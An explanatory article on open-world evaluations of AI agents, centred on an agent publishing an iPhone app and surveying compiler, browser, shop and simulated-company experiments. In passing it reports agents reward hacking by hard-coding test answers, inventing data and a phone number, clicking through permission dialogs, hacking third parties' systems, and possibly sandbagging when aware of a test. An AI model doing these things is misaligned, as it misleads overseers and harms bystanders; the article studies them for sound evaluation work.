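# Open-world evaluation of AI agents: testing whole real-world tasks such as building and publishing a mobile app

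## What an open-world evaluation is and what benchmarks miss

Early in 2026, researchers led from Princeton University gave an AI system a Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account, and told it to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. Writing the code was a small part of the job. The system also had to sign the app with the right certificates, put a privacy policy on the web, fill in Apple's questionnaires and get the app through a review by Apple's staff. Apple approved the app, and the system needed only one piece of help that a more capable system could have done without.

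In an open-world evaluation, evaluators give an AI system one or a few long tasks, usually in a live setting with real companies and websites. They step in when the system hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and they judge the attempt mainly by reading the record of what the system did. The name comes from Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues' *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). They ran the app task and described ten other experiments, all from February 2025 or later, that they also classify as open-world evaluations.

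### Agents, scaffolds and scores

The evaluators test an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to work towards a goal over many steps. A language model alone only produces text, so software called a scaffold turns that text into actions. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic scaffold that runs in a loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. The scaffold then carries out that action on a computer, adds the outcome to the model's prompt and asks for the next action. Newer scaffolds add longer memory and a schedule that runs the model again at intervals, which matters when the task includes waiting a week for Apple to review an app.

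A test result therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the same models in two scaffolds on a set of tasks that involved reproducing published research. The specialised scaffold beat the general-purpose one in 9 of 12 runs.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually graded automatically, on which many agents get comparable scores. The best-known one for programming is SWE-bench Verified. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 500 problems, each taken from an issue filed on the code-hosting site GitHub about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent changes the code, and a program runs tests to see whether the fix works. Both steps happen in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real users and services, so that the agent can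 do no damage and every agent faces the same conditions.

The usefulness of such a score depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it reflects the capability (the "construct") that the designers set out to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, uses intelligence as its example. If a test validly measures intelligence, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if it doesn't, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Reward hacking, in which an agent passes the success test without doing the intended task, is one way a score can fail to reflect the capability. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had written plausible-looking answers directly into their code to pass the automatic tests.

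### Five dimensions, none of them decisive

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations using five questions. Does the test run in a live setting with real users, services or platforms? Would the task take a person days or weeks and involve many interdependent steps? Is there a single task, or a set small enough to inspect closely? May people intervene after setting up the run? Do evaluators judge the agent mainly by reading its logs closely, or by a single average over many runs?

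The table applies these questions to SWE-bench Verified, the app task, and a case in between, which is a compiler for the C programming language. A compiler translates source code into something a machine can run. Nicholas Carlini of the AI company Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write this one from scratch.

| Dimension | SWE-bench Verified | C compiler | App task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sandbox | Sandbox | Live: Apple's review, GitHub, email |
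| Length | One code fix per task | About two weeks | 45 minutes to build and submit, then ten days in Apple's review |
| Number of tasks | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| Human intervention | None | Monitoring | Allowed, and counted |
| Method of judging | Share of tasks that pass automatic tests | Standard test suites, plus an account of strengths and failings | Published or not, plus a reading of the logs |

SWE-bench Verified fits the benchmark description on every row. The app task counts as open-world, although it isn't a clean fit, because most of its running time was spent waiting and its main success criterion was a simple yes or no. The compiler task fails the first question, but Kapoor and colleagues still count it as open-world because they judge by the overall pattern.

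A pattern works better here than a rule because, in practice, the features tend to occur together. A task that takes weeks is expensive, so evaluators run it only once or twice, which leaves them time to read the logs and to step in when a program crashes and the agent gets stuck. An evaluation without a live setting can still have most of these features, but a live setting alone isn't enough to make a benchmark an open-world evaluation. Some ordinary benchmarks of web research, such as AssistantBench and GAIA, send agents onto the real internet but are still large suites with automatic scores.

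A strict rule would also exclude much of what the term is meant to cover. Kapoor and colleagues survey ten experiments, and their summary lists the human role in five of them as set-up only. Read literally, that is a "no" to the fourth question. One of the five is a livestream of Claude playing a Pokémon game, which they elsewhere describe as having human intervention. Readers therefore learn little from the label "open-world evaluation" on a press release, and more from the answers to the five questions.

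The way people administer a test can also affect whether it counts as an open-world evaluation. OpenAI's GDPval is close to one when experts grade its long professional tasks by hand, but many published results come from a variant graded by a language model. Plenty of impressive agent work isn't an evaluation at all. Anthropic, for example, used agents to look for security holes in the Firefox browser in order to fix them. Kapoor and colleagues would count such a project only if someone systematically and publicly documented the agent's part in it.

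### The gradient of methods

Open-world evaluations sit at one end of a range of methods that Kapoor and colleagues divide into five levels:

1. Question-and-answer tests, such as MMLU and GPQA. They are cheap and cover a great deal of knowledge, often in multiple-choice form, which is a format that people almost never use when they talk to a model.
2. Open-ended chat benchmarks, such as WildBench. These capture more nuance, over one exchange or a short conversation.
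3. Agent benchmarks that record only the outcome, such as SWE-bench. The tasks are realistic, and the score shows whether the agent finished, with nothing about how.
4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis. The evaluation organisation METR does this in its work on time horizons (how long a task, in human working time, an agent can complete). Reading the logs exposes errors and reward hacking, though the tasks are still predefined and the setting is still a sandbox.
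5. Open-world evaluations.

Evaluators have moved along this range as models used up the simpler tests. Each move costs more labour per result and yields fewer results.

### How benchmarks overstate what agents can do

The most basic problem with benchmarks comes from automatic grading, which requires a program that returns pass or fail. The same program can serve as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and software reinforces whatever passes. Developers can therefore train a model on any task specified precisely enough to benchmark, and the gains may not carry over to less precisely specified work. Kapoor and colleagues point to Harbor, a leading evaluation platform that is also a platform for this kind of training.

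Scores on such tasks can rise fast. OpenAI reports that frontier models went from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. We would expect a rise this fast if developers were training on very similar tasks, or if the models had become much better programmers, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

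Leakage is a cruder mechanism. Test problems, or close paraphrases of them, end up in a model's training text, so the model has in effect seen the test before taking it. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended that others stop relying on it. OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified itself eighteen months earlier. Agents with web access can also find leaked answers during the test. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues counted eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent found the official answer online.

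Benchmarks also simplify how work is judged. SWE-bench uses tests to judge code, in place of the people who would have to accept and maintain it. According to Kapoor and colleagues, a March 2026 study by Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR found that project maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass the tests. Simple scoring rules can also hide large differences between failures. A web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number while reaching a wrong answer.

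### How they understate it

Benchmarks can also underestimate what agents can do. If a website shows the agent a CAPTCHA, the puzzle sites use to keep out automated visitors, the benchmark may record a failure at whatever the task was meant to measure. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of three benchmarks for such obstacles, including CAPTCHAs, crashing browsers and missing files. They found at least one in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. That is an upper limit on the share of failures the obstacles caused, since an agent can run into one and then fail for another reason. The models tested also date from 2025 or before. In an open-world evaluation, a person solves the CAPTCHA and records having done so, and the run continues.

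Cost also limits what benchmarks can test. The leaderboard study covered 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than two dollars a run. The single run of the app task cost about $1,000, and the compiler about $20,000. Repeating a $20,000 task hundreds of times would be too expensive, so benchmark designers keep tasks short and budgets small, and don't test agents on the long, expensive runs they may need to succeed. Cost can also determine which models are tested. The leaderboard study left Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models of the day, off one web benchmark because of an estimated cost of about $20,000. Spending more does not guarantee a better result, however. In 21 of the study's 36 comparisons, a higher setting for reasoning effort did not improve accuracy.

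Average scores also hide what an agent can do at its best. An agent that succeeds at a task once in ten attempts scores 10 percent on a benchmark, which makes it look unable to do the job. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is about 88 percent, so the agent is useful to anyone who can afford twenty attempts and recognise a successful one. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "upper-bound elicitation" for finding out what an agent can do with an ample budget and help past incidental obstacles. They want it to provide early warning, because what works today only under favourable conditions may soon work cheaply for everyone, and institutions such as app stores need time to prepare.

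In March 2026, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and produced reward-hacked solutions. One of them succeeded when a person guided it. A score based only on unaided runs would have recorded two failures without showing how close one agent was to succeeding. However, it is hard to tell how much of a guided success to credit to the agent rather than the person, which is a standing difficulty with this method.

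### What benchmarks still do better

Benchmarks are still necessary. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who conceived the app task with Sayash Kapoor, says in Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026), "Benchmarks are useful, but can't be the entire story of AI evaluation."

The great advantage of benchmarks is that different people can run the same test. A laboratory can try a new method on a shared set of tasks, publish its score, and have outsiders check it. The statistician David Donoho considers this practice the "secret sauce" behind fifty years of progress in machine learning. The leaderboard study could compare nine models on nine benchmarks. Open-world evaluations can't support such comparisons, because they run each agent only once or twice, and chance may affect the results more than the difference between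 the agents does. They also can't be repeated exactly a year later, because the websites will have changed and the second agent may find a write-up of the first attempt online. Even a flawed benchmark is usually more useful to a buyer choosing between two models, or to a researcher asking whether this year's model is better than last year's.

Reading the logs can help repair benchmarks. The leaderboard team discovered this way that a scaffold in one benchmark's official code contained actual test examples, and they dropped the results after they had already paid for the runs. But Kapoor and colleagues argue that repair has a structural limit. Many faults appear only when a more capable model finds a shortcut that the designers missed. Fixing the fault changes the test, so the older models' scores are no longer comparable with new ones unless someone runs all the older models again. Evaluators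 of a single long task have no earlier scores to keep comparable, so they can rehearse, fix what breaks, and start over.

This argument, made largely by people who run open-world evaluations, seems right within its limits. It supports using benchmarks to rank and track trends, and open-world evaluations to find out whether something is possible at all.

### Forerunners in 2023 and the founding of CRUX

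The approach predates its name. In 2023 ARC Evals, the organisation that later became METR, wanted to know whether agents could survive on their own by earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves on new machines, and changing course when a plan failed. Kinniment and colleagues thought that existing benchmarks, with their short, self-contained problems, provided little evidence about this. So they gave four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, twelve tasks that involved live systems. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a filesystem, which was the easiest, to one of the hardest, a phishing attack on a real student who had agreed to take part.

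This evaluation already used much of the later method. A human overseer could watch each run, often reviewed actions with outside effects before they went through, and intercepted the phishing emails. Overseers also repaired faulty tools. They overrode the models' refusals, ten times in one phishing run, because the aim was to test the agents' abilities, not their willingness. A person then graded every attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

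When an agent ran into a CAPTCHA in the 2023 evaluation, the overseer shut down the browsing session, and the agent tried other routes and failed. In the 2026 app task, by contrast, the evaluators told their agent in advance that it could hand CAPTCHAs to them. The 2023 team did not claim to have found the best their models could do, and warned that better scaffolds or further training might produce more dangerous agents from the same models.

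In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed replacing Turing's test of conversation with a test of whether an AI can run a profitable business. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), the AI would receive $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, finding manufacturers and selling the product online. Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years. In June 2025, near the end of that period, Anthropic and the firm Andon Labs ran a far more modest commercial test by putting a Claude agent in charge of a small office shop, which lost money in the first phase.

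By early 2026, engineers at AI companies, academics and independent groups were running long tests of this sort, each in their own way. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published example lacked at least one of these essentials: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. In response, they launched CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) in April 2026, with the app task as its first evaluation. The 17 founding members came from universities, government, industry and non-profit groups and held differing views on where AI is heading. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Princeton AI Lab funded the project. In the launch essay, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues promised a new evaluation every one to two months, on subjects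 from AI research to governance and physical tasks.

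## Choosing the task and stating what success would show

Evaluators need to decide what a test measures before they set its budget or its rules for human help, because both depend on that choice. Kapoor and colleagues' first recommendation is that evaluators name the capability under test (the construct) and say what a successful run would imply. It also helps to state what success would not imply, because readers will otherwise draw their own conclusions.

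### The app task written out

Kapoor and colleagues chose the app task because researchers had tested coding many times but had paid much less attention to the other work involved in releasing software. A developer has to sign the app, configure provisioning profiles (which authorise it to run on Apple's devices), publish a privacy policy, answer Apple's questionnaires, prepare screenshots and a description, and deal with any objections from the reviewers. They wanted to measure an agent's ability to get through all of this, including the forms, the credentials and a reviewer it does not control.

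The team asked for a simple app because an agent might have failed at a difficult one through weak programming, leaving its ability to handle the paperwork untested. In general, evaluators should make everything easy except the ability they want to measure. The agent had to do every step itself except setting up the developer account and starting the public release, which Apple's policies reserve for people.

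What a test is meant to measure also determines which obstacles are incidental. The team let the agent hand CAPTCHAs to a person because the test wasn't about whether the agent could pass as human. In a test of whether agents can open fake accounts in bulk, the CAPTCHA would be part of the task, and having a person solve it would invalidate the result.

| Claim | Would a published app support it? |
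|---|---|
| An agent can get a simple app through Apple's forms, credentials and review | Yes, for this agent with this budget and this help |
| App stores should prepare for large numbers of submissions from agents | Partly. It shows that such submissions are possible, but not how many people would make them |
| An agent can deal with a rejection | Only if Apple rejects the app first |
| The app is well made | No. Apple's approval is a coarse check on quality |
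| The agent is a good software engineer | No. The app was simple on purpose |
| The agent would usually succeed | No. There was one run |
| This model is better at the task than another | No. Only one model tried it |

The team meant the agent to handle feedback from reviewers (the row on rejection), but Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run never tested this. Evaluators can decide in advance what they want to measure, but in a live setting, how much of it the run tests depends on other people. Evaluators may therefore need to narrow their claims afterwards.

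### Eight earlier evaluations

Earlier evaluators made very different choices. The eight evaluations below ran between February 2025 and March 2026, so the results reflect what models of that period could do. Most of the details come from the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, who note that many of the experiments are described only by the people who ran them. The compiler entry also draws on Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

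| Evaluation | Length | Human role | Cost | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon (Anthropic, February 2025) | Weeks | Accounts differ | Not disclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Spent about 80 hours stuck in one area |
| AI Village (AI Digest, from April 2025) | Months | Set-up only | About $50,000 a year | Built word games, launched a newsletter | Invented facts, went round in loops |
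| Project Vend (Anthropic and Andon Labs, from June 2025) | Weeks | Monitoring | Not disclosed | Weekly profit in the second phase | People could talk the agent into giving away stock |
| Browser (Cursor, January 2026) | 1 week | Set-up only | $10,000–50,000 | Over a million lines of code; displays simple websites | Far from production quality |
| C compiler (Anthropic, February 2026) | 2 weeks | Monitoring, plus new tests during the run | Just under $20,000 | Compiled Linux; passed 99% of GCC's torture tests | Inefficient output; new fixes broke old features |
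| Office tasks (Epoch AI, February 2026) | Hours | Set-up only | $20–200 a month | Partial success on two of three tasks | Failed at basic on-screen operations, invented data |
| vinext (Cloudflare, February 2026) | About 1 week | Collaboration | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of the Next.js interface | Existing tests and tools did much of the work |
| Autoresearch (Andrej Karpathy, March 2026) | Days | Collaboration | Under $100 | Cut a training time by 11% in two days | Small gains, and no reasoning about why a change worked |

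Several of the most impressive results come from tasks with a precise target. In the vinext project, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, on top of the build tool Vite. Next.js already had an extensive test suite that could check whether each piece behaved correctly. The engineer reported builds 4.4 times faster and output files 57 percent smaller. According to Kapoor and colleagues, outside programmers then found security weaknesses and pointed out how much the project had relied on Vite and the existing tests. The result supports a claim about copying a well-tested product, which is narrower than a claim about designing one.

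Karpathy, an AI researcher, gave his agent a single number to improve, the time needed to train a small language model to the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The agent could change the model's design and training settings, and it tested its changes in five-minute runs, about a hundred of them overnight. A single numerical target makes the test inexpensive to run and the result easy to interpret. It also makes the test more like a benchmark, because the agent can improve the number without understanding why its changes work.

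AI Village, run by AI Digest, is at the other extreme. It gives several agents their own computers, a shared group chat, and open-ended goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Such goals are good for discovering failures that nobody thought to test for, such as agents trying to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, but it is hard to say in advance what a success would prove.

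Anson Ho of Epoch AI tested agents on his own organisation's work. He asked them to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with 40 parameters, write an article on AI progress in Epoch's style, and move an article from Google Docs to two websites. Open-ended work needs an expert judge, and Ho already knew what a good result looked like. His test also shows that a task can measure something other than its apparent subject, since the agents had trouble with formatting and with operating web pages by sight. Kapoor and colleagues report that the tasks agents could manage by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those they could manage through text. An evaluator interested in editorial judgement should therefore give the agent a way to publish that doesn't depend on clicking.

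Claude Plays Pokémon had a familiar human point of comparison, an advantage that evaluators often overlook. The agent spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of a game that most children finish in about 25.

Kapoor and colleagues list three new examples that appeared in the week before they launched CRUX. In MirrorCode, agents had to reimplement large programs. The second was a set of case studies in automated alignment research. In the third, a programmer used Claude Code to train models to forecast a golf tournament.

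### A compiler that builds Linux

Readers disagreed about what the compiler and browser tests measured. In a short specification, Carlini asked for a C compiler written from scratch in the programming language Rust, compatible with the widely used open-source compiler GCC, and able to compile the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work in parallel, without internet access. Each copy claimed a job by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and started again in a fresh session. No agent was in charge. After nearly 2,000 sessions, they had written about 100,000 lines of code.

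Kapoor and colleagues list the human role as monitoring, but Carlini, an expert, spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that the agents relied on to write the compiler, and he kept changing these during the run. When the agents began to break old features as they added new ones, he built a stricter checking system. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for a different fault.

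The finished compiler passed 99 percent of GCC's torture tests, a demanding suite for C compilers. It compiled the database PostgreSQL, the game Doom, and the Linux kernel for three families of processor. But it calls GCC to compile one part of Linux for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Linux needs some 16-bit code to start up on these processors, which must fit in 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version took up more than 60. The compiler also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler generates less efficient code than GCC does with all of its optimisations off.

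Some readers saw the result as months of expert engineering done in days, while others compared it with a compiler they might actually use. One complaint on the project's GitHub page was that it failed out of the box to compile "hello world", a typical beginner's first program. Both reactions can be reasonable, because a developer runs a test suite on a machine prepared for it, whereas a stranger downloads the compiler onto an ordinary machine and expects it to work. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that one expert, Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM and Clang compiler projects, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

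Cursor's browser had divided readers in the same way a month earlier. Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write a browser over one uninterrupted week. When the agents worked as equals, only two or three were effective, and the project needed a hierarchy to make use of the rest. The agents wrote their own rendering engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into what appears on screen, and it could display simple websites. People who tried to build the browser themselves complained that its welcome page hung.

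Kapoor and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the projects' failure to state what they were meant to measure. Both projects were strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to use. Many of the complaints were about quality, reliability and ease of maintenance, which a test suite barely measures.

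In Carlini's case this diagnosis is only partly right. He called the project a capability benchmark, meant to find what models "can just barely achieve today", and wrote that the compiler was not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one. But he made these points well into a long post that opened with a compiler able to build Linux, and most people repeat the opening. What the evaluation measured therefore belongs in the same sentence as the result. For example, the post could have opened with "In two weeks, agents with an excellent test suite, and an expert improving it, wrote a compiler that builds Linux but isn't ready to replace GCC."

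The compiler was still a good choice of task in one respect, because it has intermediate stages that show how far an agent got even when it fails. Carlini had given the task to earlier models in the same series. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that could pass large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 then wrote one that could.

### From a simulated vending machine to a real shop

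Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulation built by Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine over many simulated days, and a language model plays its suppliers. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the same idea with a real shop in an office. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nicknamed Claudius managed the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It lost money because it planned poorly, made up information and gave excessive discounts.

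In the second phase, with newer models and more locations, Anthropic reported a profit each week. It also invited Wall Street Journal staff to try to break the system, and they persuaded the agent to give its products away. For the third phase, Andon Labs has given an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna is supposed to make a profit, hire employees, design the brand and choose the products.

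Each phase tests something different. The first tested whether an agent could run a small shop among mostly friendly customers, the second added people trying to trick it, and the third adds employees and a long commitment. Success in one phase is weak evidence about the next, as the journalists demonstrated with an agent that was otherwise profitable. Failure also became more serious, because employees may lose their jobs if a real shop fails, whereas a simulated bankruptcy harms nobody.

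Kapoor and colleagues conclude from this history that as agents improve, evaluators have to build ever more elaborate simulations to challenge them, and eventually using the real setting is cheaper. That is plausible for a shop in an office, where the premises and customers already exist, but less obvious for a shop with a three-year lease.

### What a simulation controls and what it leaves out

For evaluators choosing between a live task and a simulation, a simulated company is the best contrast with the app task. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a fictional subscription-software business for 500 simulated days. The paper states clearly that it tests whether agents can plan over a long period under uncertainty, get information from noisy data, adapt to change, and coordinate many decisions towards one goal. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and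 its score is the cash it has at the end. If its cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers, using 34 software tools and a database of 19 tables. It cannot see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. The simulated customers follow fixed rules. An ordinary customer accepts a plan only if the price is within budget and the product seems good enough, and the required quality rises with the price. Chen and colleagues preferred rules to a language model because an agent in Vending-Bench could win over the simulated supplier with unrealistic promises.

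This design gives the evaluators a lot of control. They ran 16 models three times each with the same random seed, so market research uncovers new customer groups in the same order whatever else the agent does. They could also change one condition at a time. When they removed the competitor, the task became much easier. When they moved Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from a minimal scaffold to their makers' own coding tools, both did worse. In a test that publishes a real app, evaluators could not remove Apple's review for one run. The design also keeps costs low, with the best run of Claude Fable 5 covering 500 days of business for about $265 in model fees.

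Only three models had a run that ended with more than the starting $1 million. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in both of its other runs. A simple program with fixed rules and no language model reached $15.8 million, more than any of the models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of that program in the simulator and reported the best one, while each model had three attempts.

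Controlled conditions do not guarantee a stable result either. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported results from the researchers' earlier version of CEO-Bench. Claude Fable 5 finished with $47.2 million, Claude Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million, and all three beat the same rule-based program. In the July version, no model beats that program, and GPT-5.5's best run ends with about $33,000. Anyone who cites CEO-Bench to show that agents can or can't run a company therefore has to name the version.

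The simulation's omissions are a larger limitation. Chen and colleagues reduce the product to a numerical measure of quality because they found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing it. To keep runs affordable, they also omit fundraising, security and compliance, though compliance is much of what the app task tests. A simulated App Store would have a similar gap, because the evaluators would have to build the reviewer themselves. A rule-based reviewer would flag only problems they had anticipated, and if the reviewer were a language model, the agent might persuade it to approve the app.

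A simulation is better for comparing models, finding out which conditions make a task hard, and testing any task in which failure would hurt people. Evaluators need a live setting when what they want to measure includes people or institutions whose behaviour they can't specify. An evaluation can also fall between the two, as in Carlini's, where the agents worked in a sandbox but had to compile the real Linux kernel.

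### Four questions to ask about a candidate task

1. Does someone or something outside the team decide whether the work is acceptable? Apple's reviewers did this for the app, and the Linux kernel did it for the compiler, because it either starts up or doesn't. The browser had no such gatekeeper, which left readers to apply their own standards. The gatekeeper has to check the thing the evaluators want to measure. Apple's approval is good evidence that an agent can satisfy Apple, and poor evidence that its app is any good.

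2. Can a stranger see the end state? Anyone can look up an app in the App Store. It is much harder to check whether a group of agents has made progress towards an open-ended goal, and the evaluators' own description may be the only evidence.

3. Who is harmed if the agent fails or misbehaves? A rejected app wastes a little of a reviewer's time. If the answer includes employees, customers or strangers who never agreed to take part, evaluators should simulate those people or choose another task.

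4. Can the team afford the whole run, with a rehearsal beforehand and time to read the logs afterwards? The estimate has to include waiting, which used up most of the app task's $1,000. A team that can pay for only one attempt at a $20,000 task would do better to choose a smaller one, because a fault in the set-up could use up the whole budget before the agent has shown what it can do.

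## Preparing the run and protecting people outside it

Setting up the app task took Kapoor and colleagues about eight hours and $50 in model fees, twice what the agent later spent on building and submitting the app. They had to configure the machine, get the logging to work and set up accounts for the agent. A mistake in the setup can ruin an expensive run. In a live setting, it can also harm people who never agreed to take part, as several organisations discovered in the summer of 2026.

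### The scaffold and the machine

The team needed a scaffold that could operate a browser and keep an agent working for days. They chose OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. They kept most of its default settings so that the result would reflect what an ordinary user could expect. Using a general-purpose scaffold conflicts slightly with the aim of finding the best an agent can do, because one built for Apple's forms might have done better. But a warning to app stores is more convincing if the agent runs on off-the-shelf software. The team accepted OpenClaw's known security risks for the test but noted that these might deter real users.

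The team did change how often the agent woke up. OpenClaw normally wakes its agent every 30 minutes, but the team added a helper agent that checked the main agent's output and woke it every five minutes to look for news from Apple. Over ten days, that comes to 2,880 checks instead of 480. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter interval added significantly to the bill, and learning the result 25 minutes sooner was of little use because Apple's reviews often take days.

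The agent had administrator rights on a macOS virtual machine, a simulated Mac that runs as a program on another computer. It could see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard. The task required broad permissions, but an agent with this much control can also dismiss many of the machine's own warnings. When a macOS permission dialog appeared during rehearsals, the agent took a screenshot and clicked "Allow". Apple blocks simulated clicks on its most sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, so a person had to handle those. Evaluators who want a barrier the agent can't cross should put it outside the machine, in the network or the accounts.

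A virtual machine protects only the evaluators' other computers. If it has open internet access, the agent can still reach anyone on the internet.

### Accounts, logs and money

Dedicated email, GitHub and Apple accounts, like those in the app task, keep the agent out of the evaluators' own mail and projects, and the team can cut off its access by changing a few passwords. But the evaluators remain responsible, because anything the agent submits through a developer account is in the account holder's name.

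The logs covered the agent's actions, its reasoning text and its screenshots. Logging has to work before the run begins, because evaluators who run a task only once can't recover what they failed to record. Network traffic is also worth recording because it helps to show what reached the outside world, while a transcript shows what the agent tried to do.

Kapoor and colleagues deliberately erred towards a large budget, but a task that includes waiting still needs a spending limit because its cost depends on how long someone else takes. During Apple's review, the agent at first cost $35 an hour. It later cut this to $3 an hour without prompting, but at the early rate the full ten days would have cost about $8,400. One solution is to set separate limits for work and for waiting. When the agent reaches the waiting limit, the evaluators can wake it less often and let the run continue.

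### Rehearsing without Apple

The team first held two dry runs, rehearsals without the outside parties involved in the real run. In these, the agent wrote and built an app, logged in to App Store Connect (Apple's website for submitting apps), fetched certificates and filled in forms. The team found several faults in the scaffold and fixed them before the real run.

Both dry runs stopped before submission because test submissions would have added to Apple's review queue. Reviewers would have spent time on apps nobody meant to publish, and other developers would have waited longer.

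Nobody rehearsed the wait for Apple's decision. The agent spent nearly all the money during this wait and also lost track of its credentials. A team could rehearse this stage without inconveniencing anyone by using a mock review page that shows "waiting" for a day or two and then returns a rejection. A rehearsal would probably have shown that checking every five minutes was wasteful, and it would have given the agent practice with objections, which Apple's reviewers never raised.

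### Deciding in advance what ends the run

Kapoor and colleagues checked on their agent once a day, mainly to catch silent stalls, and the agent could message them for help. That is enough if the worst likely outcome is a stalled run. A fuller set of rules for a similar test might look like this:

| Event | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reaches the limit | Software | Pauses the run until someone decides whether more money would help |
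| A program crashes or the agent stalls | The person on duty | Restarts it and records the intervention |
| The agent acts outside its written scope | A live monitor | Blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person |
| An outsider complains | Anyone on the team | Stops the run and replies |
| The agent concludes that it can't finish | The agent | Ends the run and reports why |

Evaluators can easily forget to give the agent a way to abandon the task. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a hacking exercise after its practice target went offline. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it could not, and it went on to break into third parties' systems. It tried to abort seven more times during the run.

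### What to tell the agent

Evaluators also have to decide whether to tell the agent about the test. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research have found that models increasingly notice tests without being told and sometimes behave differently as a result. A model's recognition that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness.

The CRUX team told their agent that it was being evaluated. They said they would judge it on how often it relied on unnecessary help, and that it could freely hand over certain tasks, such as solving CAPTCHAs. They worried that without these rules the agent might avoid asking for help even when it should, and so seem less capable than it was.

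Kapoor and colleagues give two reasons for telling the agent about the test. First, hiding a test from a capable model is increasingly futile. CRUX also publishes its plans, so a future agent could come across a description of its own test while working on it. Second, awareness matters less in a test of capability than in a test of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend), which a model could pass by behaving well only while someone is watching. An agent that gets an app into the App Store has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

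This argument works for the main result, because getting Apple to approve the app was an achievement even if the agent knew it was being tested. It is weaker for failures, because an agent that recognises a test could hold back on purpose, and evaluators might not be able to tell this from inability.

It is also weaker for the number of interventions, the team's secondary measure. That number depends partly on when the agent chooses to ask for help, and the team had told the agent that unnecessary requests would count against it. An agent can lower the number by being more capable or by guessing when it should have asked. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent a phone number for Apple's form.

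One run can't show whether penalizing requests for help makes agents more likely to make things up, but a comparison would be cheap. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, so evaluators could run 20 rehearsals that stop before submission for about $500. They would tell the agent in half of the rehearsals that requests for help count against it, tell it in the rest that they don't, and compare how often it makes something up. Meanwhile, evaluators can add facts that only they know, such as their phone number and address, to the list of things the agent may freely ask for.

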